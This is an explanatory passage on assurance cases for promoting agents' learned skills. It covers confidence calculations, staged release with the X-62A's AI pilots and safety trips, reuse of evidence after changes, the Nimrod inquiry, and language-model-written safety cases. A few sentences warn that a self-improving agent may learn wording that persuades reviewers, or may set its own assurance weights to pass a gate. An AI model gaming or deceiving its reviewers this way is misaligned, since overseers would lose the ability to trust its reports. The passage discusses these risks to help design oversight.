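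Numerical confidence in the case is calculated only after reviewers have accepted the logic and dealt with the defeaters. The calculation starts with the evidence and works up to the top claim. At each step, the right formula depends on how the smaller claims support the larger one.

#### When every part must hold

Call one minus confidence the doubt, and write d for the doubt in each smaller claim. If the larger claim requires all n smaller claims to be true, then

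confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

with a minimum of zero. This sum of doubts is safe however the claims are related. The same reasoning reduced two limits at 95 percent confidence to a combined 90 percent when a clerk audited the refund checker.

The guaranteed confidence falls quickly as an argument grows, reaching zero with twenty smaller claims at 95 percent each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues, for example, examined a plan to take a dangerous AI system offline within a week. They were 48 percent confident that monitoring would detect an attack in time, 81 percent that staff would then update the safety case in time, and 56 percent that they would then withdraw the system in time. The doubts add up to 115 percent, so the formula gives zero.

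Here, though, each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that multiplying the three confidences is then exactly right, which gives 21.8 percent. They no longer recommend either formula for every step, but both remain useful where one failed step makes the whole chain fail.

#### When different evidence supports the same claim

Two methods that find different mistakes should give more confidence together than either alone. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's report, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run. Testing gives 95 percent confidence in the claim, and static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, gives 90 percent.

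Testing leaves a doubt of 5 percent. If the methods are independent, static analysis removes nine tenths of that doubt, which leaves 0.5 percent. The general formula is the product of doubts:

confidence = 1 − (d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ)

The combined confidence is 99.5 percent, but the calculation depends on a sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent. If confidence in that sideclaim is 90 percent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5 by 0.9 and get about 89.5 percent.

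This is less than the 95 percent from testing alone, so adding static analysis seems to have lowered confidence. The multiplication assigns zero confidence to the case where the methods are dependent, even though the test results would still count as evidence. If the methods overlapped completely, confidence would still be 95 percent, the higher of the two methods' figures. Including that case gives 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 percent. A team that used the simpler calculation could reward developers for leaving out useful evidence.

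Dependence between items of evidence matters more when each item is weak. If two items each give 49 percent confidence, multiplying their doubts leaves about 26 percent doubt, or 74 percent confidence, but the true confidence could be anywhere from 49 to 98 percent. If one language model wrote both the tests and the review of a skill, a figure near the bottom of that range is more plausible.

#### When the parts cover different hazards

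For separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted sum. Each weight w is the share of the total risk that belongs to one hazard, c is the confidence that the system handles that hazard, and the weights add up to one:

confidence = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Their example has two hazards and a third category for everything else, including both hazards at once:

| Part | Share of the risk | Confidence | Contribution |
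|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 alone | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Hazard 2 alone | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| Everything else | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 90.5% |

With 99 percent confidence that the three parts cover everything without overlapping, the result is 89.6 percent.

This figure can be read as the chance that the skill handles one dangerous situation, picked according to the weights. The chance that it handles all three kinds is at most 80 percent, the lowest of the three confidences, and could be as low as 65 percent, which is 100 percent minus the sum of the three doubts. A shop that wants to claim that every hazard is under control should use this lower range of 65 to 80 percent.

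### Whether a test separates good skills from bad ones

These formulas need a confidence figure for each item of evidence. A high figure may mean that the evidence is good, or only that the reviewer was already confident. The likelihood ratio helps to tell these apart:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | good skill) / P(pass | bad skill)

The likelihood ratio of a test is the probability that a good skill passes divided by the probability that a bad one does. Multiplying the odds that the skill is good before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. If the ratio is 1, the result gives no information about whether the skill is good.

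Suppose a good refund skill fails once in 1,000 requests and a bad one fails once in 100. The good skill has a 74 percent chance of passing 299 tests without a failure, and the bad one has about a 5 percent chance, so the good skill is about 15 times as likely to pass. A reviewer who began with even odds would be about 94 percent confident after a pass that the skill was good. But if the bad skill's only fault is paying twice, and the checker can't detect double payments, both skills are equally likely to pass however many tests the shop runs, and a pass leaves the reviewer at even odds.

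Bloomfield and Rushby work through a model of software testing with invented inputs. A correct system passes 98.53 percent of the time and an incorrect one 33.07 percent, a ratio of only about 3. A pass raises confidence that the system is correct from about 98.5 percent to 99.49 percent. If confidence had started at even odds, the same pass would have raised it to only 75 percent.

Most of the trouble comes from the checker. In a revised model, the team begins testing only if it judges the specification clear enough. An incorrect system then passes 13.33 percent of the time and a correct one 99.45 percent. The ratio of correct to incorrect pass rates rises to about 7.5, so a pass would raise confidence that the system is correct from 50 to 88 percent. For a learned skill, an hour spent clarifying the refund policy might raise confidence more than another thousand tests.

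The logarithm of this ratio is one of several "confirmation measures" of how strongly evidence supports a claim. It comes from the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the Second World War. It is positive for supporting evidence, zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby use such measures to look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. After 299 clean tests, another clean test would be unsurprising even if the claim were false. A bank statement that matches the shop's order records to the cent would be more informative, because the two would probably not match if the skill had paid people twice.

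Likelihood ratios also show a problem with the product of doubts. Suppose a reviewer is 90 percent confident in a program before seeing any evidence. Testing raises this to 95 percent. Static analysis alone leaves it at 90 percent, so the analysis adds nothing. The product of doubts nevertheless gives 99.5 percent, because it counts the reviewer's original confidence twice. Checking the likelihood ratio first should exclude a worthless analysis, but one that helped only a little would still get too much credit.

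### Graydon and Holloway's criticism

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in an assurance case, usually illustrating each with one example that gives a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such methods for NASA. They varied the published examples and found implausible results for nine of the methods. The other three had no suitable worked example to vary.

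In one example, a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. The argument therefore depends on whether A and B are the only hazards. The method gave these results:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

A reviewer who was almost certain that the list had missed a hazard would still be 86 percent confident that the system was safe, so a gate with an 85 percent threshold would let it through.

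Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach this calculation, because a reviewer would already have rejected an argument with such an implausible sideclaim. Their arithmetic is also better here. They multiply the 90 percent confidence in the rest of the argument by the confidence in the list, so the three results would be 89.9, 76.5 and 0.09 percent.

A simple average of confidence across the parts of an argument depends on how the argument is divided. If one part has 95 percent confidence and another has 50 percent, the average is 72.5 percent. Dividing the strong part into ten, each still at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent, although the system is unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, since real arguments divide naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence. A better defence of averaging is to have the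 ten pieces share the original part's weight, which keeps the average at 72.5 percent. An agent that fills in its own assurance case should not be able to choose the weights.

The new method avoids the worst of these results, but Graydon and Holloway also want evidence that such numbers are trustworthy when ordinary practitioners calculate them. Different people should get similar numbers for the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should give similar numbers, and systems with higher numbers should have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why their formulas are reasonable but report no trials that test whether the numbers meet these conditions.

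Checking the reviewer's judgement before the arithmetic still leaves someone to decide when a doubtful sideclaim is true enough to proceed. That decision may matter more than any later calculation.

### What a confidence threshold can mean

Suppose a shop promotes a skill only if the calculated confidence is at least 95 percent. Graydon and Holloway complain that few methods explain how to use such a number to make a decision, so a reader can't tell whether a given figure is too low, sufficient or higher than necessary. According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, slides from the project that built software for Assurance 2.0, assessors use the calculated doubt to find weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments. It is not meant for overall decisions.

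A shop could still give the threshold a definite meaning by linking it to the consequences of being wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby include a formula for this. If P is the confidence in the case, R₁ the risk if the case is right and R₀ the risk if it is wrong, the overall risk is

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₀

Suppose the refund skill makes one wrong payment per 1,000 requests if its claim is true and 50 per 1,000 if it is false. At 95 percent confidence in the claim, the shop should expect about 3.5 wrong payments per 1,000 requests, mostly because of the 5 percent chance that the claim is false. To keep the expected number at two, the shop needs 98 percent confidence. If a separate check would limit wrong payments to 10 per 1,000 when the claim is false, 89 percent is enough. The right threshold depends on what happens when the claim is false, so a single threshold for every skill would be hard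 to justify.

An organisation could also treat a confidence threshold as a prediction of how often its reviewers will be right. Rushby takes 90 percent confidence to mean that at most one of ten systems that pass the same evaluation would ever have a critical failure. Aircraft makers produce too few systems to test such a prediction well, but an organisation with hundreds of learned skills could try. If its reviewers gave 95 percent confidence to the claims about 100 skills and later found that 20 of the claims were false, it would know the reviewers had been overconfident. Until it has such a record, the number mainly helps reviewers explain where they disagree.

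A threshold of 95 percent can't mean that the skill handles 95 percent of requests correctly. Nor can a case meet the threshold by using strong evidence in one part to make up for a missing part. When less is at stake, Rushby would accept less or weaker evidence but keep every claim the argument needs. A skill that tidies meeting notes may need only 59 tests without a failure, compared with 2,995 for the refund skill, but its checker still has to recognise a bad set of notes.

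## Provisional promotion and the reuse of evidence after a change

Some doubts about a skill remain no matter how many tests the shop runs. The shop's test account may never be as slow as the live payment system is on the Monday after Christmas, and no tester will think of every wording that customers use. The shop can learn about such things through a staged release, in which it promotes the skill provisionally for a small amount of real work and checks the results before allowing more.

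A staged release can easily be circular. A shop that lets an untested skill make unlimited payments for a month to find out whether to trust it with that power has already trusted it. The trial needs a different claim that the shop can support in advance. Suppose the refund skill pays from a separate account that holds $1,000, and a clerk checks every completed refund before adding more money. If the shop stops the trial when the clerk finds a wrong payment, it can claim, using the account balance as evidence, that it will lose at most $1,000 in refunds however bad the skill is.

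The results of a trial can be circular too. A shop might count a refund as correct because the customer did not complain, but a customer who receives $80 twice may well say nothing. SkillForge moves a new skill from "trial" to "active" after enough uses, whether or not they succeeded, so it treats use itself as evidence.

### From running without effect to wider use

A cautious release of the refund skill might have four steps:

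| Step | What the skill does | What the shop can learn | What it still can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running without effect | Records the refund it would pay, while clerks handle the request | How the skill copes with current requests | Whether its real payments go through once |
| Supervised use | Pays after a clerk approves | How the skill works with the live payment system | What happens when nobody checks first |
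| Small exposure | Pays by itself, up to a fixed number of requests | How often it pays wrongly in normal use | Whether it has rare faults |
| Wider use | Handles all requests covered by the claim | Whether rarer faults exist | How it copes with conditions that haven't occurred yet |

While the skill runs without effect, the clerks shouldn't see its answers, because they might copy them. If the skill and the clerks disagree on 30 of 1,000 requests, a supervisor should judge those 30 and also check a sample of the other 970, because the skill and the clerks could have made the same mistake.

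During supervised use, the shop has to count every mistake the skill makes, including those a clerk catches before they reach customers. If it counts only the wrong payments that go out, and the clerk catches nine mistakes out of ten, the skill's error rate will appear to be a tenth of what it is.

For the small exposure, the shop should choose requests at random from everything the claim covers. Starting with the easiest requests is safer, but 500 easy refunds are poor evidence about partly returned orders.

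Demotion moves a skill back to an earlier step or out of use. One wrong payment doesn't refute a claim of at most one per 1,000 requests, because a skill with exactly that error rate will make two or more in 26 percent of batches of 1,000. It will make three or more in only 8 percent of batches, while a skill with an error rate of five per 1,000 will do so in about 88 percent. A shop could reasonably return the skill to supervised use after three wrong payments in a batch, since an unnecessary demotion takes only some of the clerks' time. The shop should stop the skill immediately after a single payment above $100, because the claim is that there will be none.

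### How past success supports more use

In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini work out how far this kind of gradual release can be justified for self-driving cars. Nobody can show before release that such a car is as safe as a good human driver, but a company can run a few cars and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop and his colleagues find this approach sound in the right circumstances.

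In a simple version of the arithmetic, which uses the worst-case reasoning of conservative Bayesian inference, the shop wants to know whether the skill will pay anyone twice. Let θ be its confidence, before any use, that the skill has no fault that could cause this. If there is such a fault, it causes a double payment with an unknown probability q on each request. After n requests without a double payment, the probability that the next m will also have none is

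[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n + m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

The shop doesn't know q, so it uses whichever value gives the lowest result. With θ at 90 percent and a next batch as large as the record so far, the worst q is about 0.72/n. This table shows the worst-case probability of at least one double payment in the next batch:

| Next batch | 50% sure there is no fault | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
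| The first batch, whatever its size | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| A tenth of the requests so far | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| As many as so far | 17.2% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Ten times as many as so far | 40.4% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

Only the size of the next batch relative to the record matters. A shop with 1,000 clean refunds can process another 100 at very little risk, but it would still have most of its original doubt about another 10,000. The top row shows why the decision to start a trial can't rest on the trial's results. Before any use, the shop has only its prior confidence and whatever limits the damage.

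The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The skill and the language model behind it stay the same.
- Requests in the next batch resemble earlier ones, and double payments occur independently.
- Somebody notices every double payment.
- The shop's initial confidence comes from other evidence, such as a review of the code.
- The skill might really have no such fault.

Wider use often breaks the assumption that requests will be similar. If the shop expands from region A to region B, its record from region A may be weak evidence of how the skill will perform when customers write differently or the payment system responds more slowly.

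The shop cannot plausibly assume that a skill will never misread an email, so for these errors it can limit the expected loss instead. If refunds are at most $100 and the shop can tolerate an expected loss of $1,000 per stage, 149 clean tests justify 500 requests at 95 percent confidence. If those are also clean, the 649 results justify about 2,170 more, and if those are clean too, the shop can allow about 9,400. Each stage can be a little over three times as large as all the earlier tests and requests combined.

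This plan grows quickly but is strict. A skill that fails exactly once in 1,000 requests has about a 6 percent chance of reaching the last stage without a wrong payment, compared with about 75 percent for one that fails once in 10,000. A shop that wants to promote skills that barely meet the claim must allow some failures from the start and accept slower growth.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force has used staged release for AI agents that fly a fighter aircraft. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AI agents flew it on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some agents practised dogfighting and others fought beyond visual range, all against simulated opponents.

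Teams normally begin such work in software simulation, then add real hardware to the simulation before live flight, as *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, still gained new evidence from live flights of its AI agents. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

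Engineers could change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. The official accounts don't describe the sign-off for each change, but the laboratory says the aircraft's "safety trip" system allowed such quick changes without airworthiness problems. The Air Current reports that this system monitors over 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force had proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when it installed the AI. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, could therefore rate every test as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16.

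The computers that host the agents are also separate from the F-16's own flight controls. The Air Force checked this before any agent flew. Chris Cotting, the school's research director, told Breaking Defense that early flights showed the upgrade hadn't broken the automatic return to normal controls (*Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI*, 2023).

The evidence that the aircraft could recover from an agent's mistakes was thus separate from the evidence that the agent flew well, and it remained valid when the agent changed. Only the evidence about how well the agent flew had to be replaced, which allowed the team to work very quickly. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres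 and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements with a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during those dogfights, which is encouraging but weak evidence about how often they would need to. Even 21 clean flights by one unchanged agent would rule out only intervention rates above about 13 percent per flight, and here the software kept changing.

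More recent tests have given the agents harder tasks while keeping pilots on board:

- In September 2024, the X-62A flew with a run-time monitor that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. It passed all 14 test points, including some where pilots deliberately pushed against the limits, as *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports.
- In February 2026, The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) described tests in which pilots could disengage an agent designed to evade missiles.
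- In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. It made 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, adds that a parallel programme tested another company's agent and stronger rules to keep agents within limits set by the user.
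- In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet. The engineers left the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can take over with a switch.

The agents are still at the equivalent of the refund skill's supervised use more than three years after their first flights, partly because they fly test aircraft. This also shows that an agent can gain a great deal of real experience while still under supervision.

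A shop can likewise keep its limits separate from the agent, with the account limit and hourly cap as its safety trips. But a pilot can usually regain control of the aircraft after an agent's mistake, while a shop may never get a refund back, so its limits have to block a bad payment before it is sent.

### Keeping the case current

An assurance case describes a skill and its surroundings at one moment, and both will change. The owners of a dynamic assurance case connect it to data from the skill's use, so they can see when a claim has lost its support. For each important assumption, they choose something to measure and a value that triggers a review.

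For example, the refund skill that makes a wrong payment on one in 50 partly returned orders exceeds its overall limit of one in 1,000 once such orders make up about 2.6 percent of requests. The shop could set an alarm at 2.5 percent and send those orders to a clerk whenever it goes off. Software can safely suspend part of a promotion automatically, but a person should decide when to restore it, because the alarm covers only the assumptions someone thought to measure.

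Clause 12.2 of Defence Standard 00-056 requires a similar review, in which the contractor compares the safety case with service data and looks for differences, such as a higher risk than predicted or use outside the stated limits. The Ministry of Defence notes that machine-learning components may produce large amounts of data, and that when a system operates remotely it may not be obvious whether an incident has occurred. It considers automated logging and analysis vital in such cases, but expects much of the analysis to need engineering judgement as well as statistics.

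Clause 11, on change control, requires the contractor to record the exact configuration of each delivered system and to have a way to assess the safety effect of any change, planned or unplanned. After a change, the contractor must update the hazard analysis and make sure the safety case is still valid. The Ministry adds that fast development methods need more attention to safety during changes, which also applies to an agent that rewrites its skills every night.

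The standard also requires the contractor to plan each installation so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, the previous configuration can be restored. For a skill, this means keeping the old version, its settings and the model it ran on. But if the shop has moved to a new payment interface since it last used version 6 of the refund skill, the evidence for version 6 may no longer apply. Rolling back also can't recover money that the new version has already paid out.

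Updating the documents after every small change takes a lot of work, but not updating them makes the argument less accurate. The Ministry leaves the decision of when to update to judgement, but a team with hundreds of skills needs a rule.

### When old evidence still counts

In *SCAFFOLD*, Cho and Gupta propose such a rule. Let e be an item of evidence for a claim φ, collected in context c₁, and let c₂ be the new context. R(e, φ) is the list of premises that must hold for the evidence to support the claim. The evidence carries over only if it supported the claim in c₁ and, for every premise r in R(e, φ),

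Pres(r, c₁, c₂) = true

Pres records whether a premise still holds after the change, as true, false or unknown. Unknown counts as false until somebody investigates, so the evidence can't help justify using the skill.

The rule applies to each item of evidence separately. If the refund skill gets a $150 request from region B, where a supervisor must approve it, the test that it sends correctly formatted messages to the payment system still counts, provided the format hasn't changed. The tests of the old approval rule don't count. It is unknown whether earlier successful settlements are relevant to region B.

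The team can't discard a failed test as out of date just because the context has since changed, as the failure may still reveal a fault. Cho and Gupta require the team to consider it separately as a possible defeater. Otherwise, a developer could erase a bad record by changing the context.

The decision about the skill then has three possible outcomes. The skill is denied if there is a known prohibition, such as a missing approval that nobody can obtain. The agent may proceed if there is no prohibition, the required evidence is in place, and no serious question remains open. In every other case, the skill needs a test or a review.

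#### The invoice example

Cho and Gupta illustrate the saving with an invented skill that checks invoices. It has passed 12 checks, three in each of four groups: identity and permissions, reading the documents, calculating tax, and delivering the audit log. The tax software's supplier then releases a version that rounds amounts differently, and nothing else changes.

Only the three tax checks depend on the old rounding. The team repeats those and keeps the other nine. If each check costs k and working out what the change affects costs h, then

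saving = 12k − (3k + h) = 9k − h

The cost h includes mapping the dependencies, reviewing them and running any extra test of the whole skill. At $20 a check, the team saves money only if h is below $180. If drawing the map costs $150 and each use of it costs $50, the team loses $20 on the first such change but saves $130 on the next.

The nine old results support only their own narrow claims. They don't show that the whole skill still produces correct invoices, so the team may also need an end-to-end test. If it would need the same test after repeating all 12 checks, the test doesn't change how much work the team saves by reusing the nine results.

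For many skills, repeating everything will be simplest. An automated test may cost less than a cent to run, much less than an engineer's time to decide whether to skip it. The rule is more useful for evidence that is slow or expensive to replace, such as the ten hours a clerk spends judging 299 refunds or a month of supervised use.

#### Premises nobody listed

The rule can still give the wrong answer if the list of premises is incomplete. Marking a premise as unknown helps only if someone has listed it. In the backup example, the list includes the file's existence and its checksum. Both remain valid after the database upgrade, so the old evidence still passes the rule even though the backup cannot be restored. In the invoice example, the new rounding might also affect how the skill reads documents or formats its log. If nobody knows this, some of the nine results the team keeps may be wrong.

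Cho and Gupta prove that evidence remains admissible if, among other conditions, every premise it needs is on the list and still holds, but they concede that this result depends mostly on the assumption that the list is complete. Their proof doesn't show that the claim is true or that anyone can find all the premises with reasonable effort. A developer could also leave out an inconvenient premise. They add that existing methods for choosing which software tests to repeat might make the same decisions equally well, given the same map of dependencies.

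A team can test its map by repeating a few randomly chosen checks whose old results it would otherwise reuse. If one of them fails after a change that supposedly didn't affect it, the map is missing something, and the team should repeat all the checks. This wouldn't help with the backup, because its old checks would still pass.

### Maintaining a whole library

Small problems also accumulate in a skill library as agents add duplicates and the surrounding software changes. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that maintains the library between tasks. The program gives each skill a contract that lists when to call it, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result and how it is known to fail.

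The program scores each skill on how often it is useful, whether it duplicates another, whether its output suits the skills that depend on it, how often it fails, and whether it has its own check. It then merges duplicates, repairs or retires bad skills, and adds missing checks. It can also add adapters that convert one skill's output into the form another needs. For example, an adapter could fix a mismatch between dollars and cents if the contracts state the units.

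On ALFWorld, the household simulation, an agent with the full system and a library of 200 skills solved 79.5 percent of tasks, compared with 71.9 percent without the maintenance between tasks. Other agents gained much less from a maintained library, between zero and 2.9 percentage points. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they built the library partly from artificially damaged skills and that real, long-running agents still need testing.

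A maintenance pass over 2,000 skills takes less than a second and needs almost no calls to a language model, so a shop could run it every night. But a good health score is poor evidence for promotion. A refund skill that sometimes pays twice could get a perfect score if agents used it often, it had no duplicates, its data formats matched and its faulty checker recorded every payment as a success.

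The published maintenance algorithm also has no step that tests a repaired or merged skill before returning it to the library. In an assurance case, each repaired skill is a new version and must pass the acceptance gate again. The shop could use the scores to decide which skills to review first and treat the changes as proposals until they pass.

*SKILL.nb* limits the damage from a change by dividing a workflow into steps. Each step can run as code while its checks pass, and fall back to written instructions that the agent interprets if they fail. On a web benchmark, repairs to these workflows caused regressions in 4.2 percent of cases, compared with 15 to 17 percent for other systems that store what they learn. Workflows learned on one version of GitLab performed about as well on two later versions as workflows learned on those versions.

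The fallback keeps the skill working when its code no longer fits, but it also changes the skill, because the agent now follows written instructions instead of running the code. If the shop tested the refund step only as code, those tests don't show how the agent will follow the instructions. The shop must either test both routes or have the skill pass the request to a clerk when the code's checks fail.

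## Whether assurance cases catch errors, and who should write them

An assurance case is worth writing and keeping current only if it helps people find mistakes they would otherwise miss. Engineers have used assurance cases for decades, but few researchers have measured how much the cases help, and one of the best-documented ones failed completely.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. The design flaws behind the accident were 17 to 37 years old.

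The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss. The actual case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames three organisations:

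- BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". At the handover, it deliberately kept quiet about how many there were.
- The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as tolerable.
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of the reports.

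The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was on BAE's list as number H73, among those left open. Anyone who had insisted on an answer about H73 might have saved the crew. But most people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They still assumed so after a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while work on the case was under way. People could easily become just as confident in a refund skill with a year of clean records.

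Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to remind authors to look for risks instead of assuming safety. The armed services and their regulator, rather than contractors, would write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each case would be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he also warned about yards-long GSN diagrams whose complexity gives false comfort. He still called safety cases invaluable when used properly.

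The Ministry's 2023 standard kept the old name. But the Military Aviation Authority's manual now has a chapter on the Nimrod mistakes, and ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, describes them in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

For learned skills, the most useful recommendation is about who should write the assurance case. A model that writes the case for a refund skill is like a consultant who writes the safety case for an aircraft without having seen it. The shop's clerks may know that some customers send back an empty box, but a model working from the written policy may not.

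### Flaws in published arguments

The Nimrod case was unusually bad. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in more ordinary safety arguments. They found eight public ones and chose three that a non-specialist could follow. Two of the researchers independently read each argument and marked every faulty inference they found, then agreed on a final list.

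| Subject of the argument | Flaws marked by A | Flaws marked by B | Marked by both | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing Europe's airspace as a single system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In the first argument, four statements supported the claim that a training course for flight crews was valid, but three of them said only that somebody had specified parts of the course. In the third argument, the claim that the whole airspace was safe was based on the safety of each region and left out aircraft that pass from one region's controllers to the next. A team makes the same mistake when it assumes that skills will work together because each passed its own tests.

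The two reviewers found surprisingly different flaws. In the first argument, they agreed only on flaws involving irrelevant evidence, and nearly all of those were the same inference repeated. Reviewer A found ten flaws of other kinds and reviewer B found three, with none in common.

The method biologists use to estimate an animal population from two separate catches also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. If the reviewers independently find a and b flaws, with m in common, the total is about ab/m. For the third argument, that is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The reviewers found 14 different flaws between them, so about six probably remained. The true number is higher if both reviewers tended to notice the same obvious flaws.

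The study is small, and two of the arguments were preliminary. The reviewers judged the reasoning, not the safety of the systems, so a flawed argument may still have had a true conclusion. But the study suggests that specialists publish weak arguments and that a single reviewer misses many of the weaknesses.

Greenwell and colleagues sorted the fallacies relevant to safety into 33 types. They left out deliberate deception because they assumed safety arguments don't contain it. That assumption is less likely to hold for self-improving agents, since an agent rewarded for getting its skills accepted may learn whatever wording persuades the reviewer.

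### What is known about whether they work

NASA has funded some of the main research on whether assurance cases work. In *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015), Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields. For a second report, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), they reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners.

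According to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020), the second report identifies seven claims about assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, assign responsibility better and offer an efficient route to certification. Many practitioners were positive about them, but the literature contained very little systematic testing, and the interviewees were describing their own work. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) also relies on interviews, with nine participants. Engineers can explain why they find a method useful, but they can't easily know which accidents it prevented.

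Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, but add that the value of most safety activities is also an open question. A fair test would compare safety cases with another use of the same money, such as following a detailed standard. However, nobody will pay to develop a railway twice to make that comparison, and companies rarely publish their safety cases.

Learned skills could make such an experiment possible. An organisation could randomly assign half of its candidate skills to an acceptance gate alone and half to a gate and a short assurance case, then count the faulty skills in each group. If 10 percent of skills were faulty with the gate alone and 5 percent with both, the experiment would need about 435 skills in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for one shop, but a company that supplies skills to thousands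 of shops could run the experiment.

### Confirmation bias and the usual reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases may do harm even when money is not a constraint. Someone asked to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which is confirmation bias. Habli and colleagues consider this risk credible, and Haddon-Cave similarly complained that military safety cases had become self-fulfilling prophecies. Sujan (2016) also cites Leveson on the lack of evidence that safety cases help regulators.

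In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that published data, for example from the North Sea, do not support Leveson's statement about safety cases in offshore oil and gas. Wilkinson also thinks that Leveson gives the Nimrod too much weight and neither shows nor sets out to show that safety cases don't work.

The usual remedy for the bias is to have an independent reviewer check the case and to record the evidence against the case. NASA's *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* considers ways to counteract the bias. The British defence standard requires contractors to look for counter-evidence, which a reviewer can attach to the argument as a defeater.

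But the Nimrod had an independent adviser, and the ruptured duct was counter-evidence. An independent review helps only if the reviewers read the case and somebody has to act on what they find. Somebody also has to actually look for counter-evidence. Greenwell and colleagues call it a fallacy to conclude that no other hazards exist because nobody has evidence of any, unless there has been a thorough search. "We have had no reports of double payments" is therefore much weaker evidence than "a clerk compared 300 refunds with the bank statement and found no double payments."

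An organization can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting flaws in old promotion cases, for example by swapping in a test report for the wrong version. Greenwell and colleagues planned a similar test, in which they would insert fallacies into safety arguments at random and see how many of the fallacies people found. A reviewer who misses six out of ten planted flaws is too unreliable to be the only safeguard.

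### When a model writes the case

The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages, so engineers have reason to want help from language models. In *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 produce 32 safety cases for two systems, an X-ray machine and a car component that recognises tyre noise. They varied how much they told the model about GSN and the system, then compared its drafts with existing cases. They judged the drafts "moderately accurate and reasonable", and often close in meaning to the originals.

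Similarity to a good case is the wrong measure for a promotion decision, because a draft could match the Nimrod's hazard list almost word for word and leave out only H73. GPT-4 is now very old, and current models would surely write better drafts, but a more fluent draft may make such an omission harder to notice.

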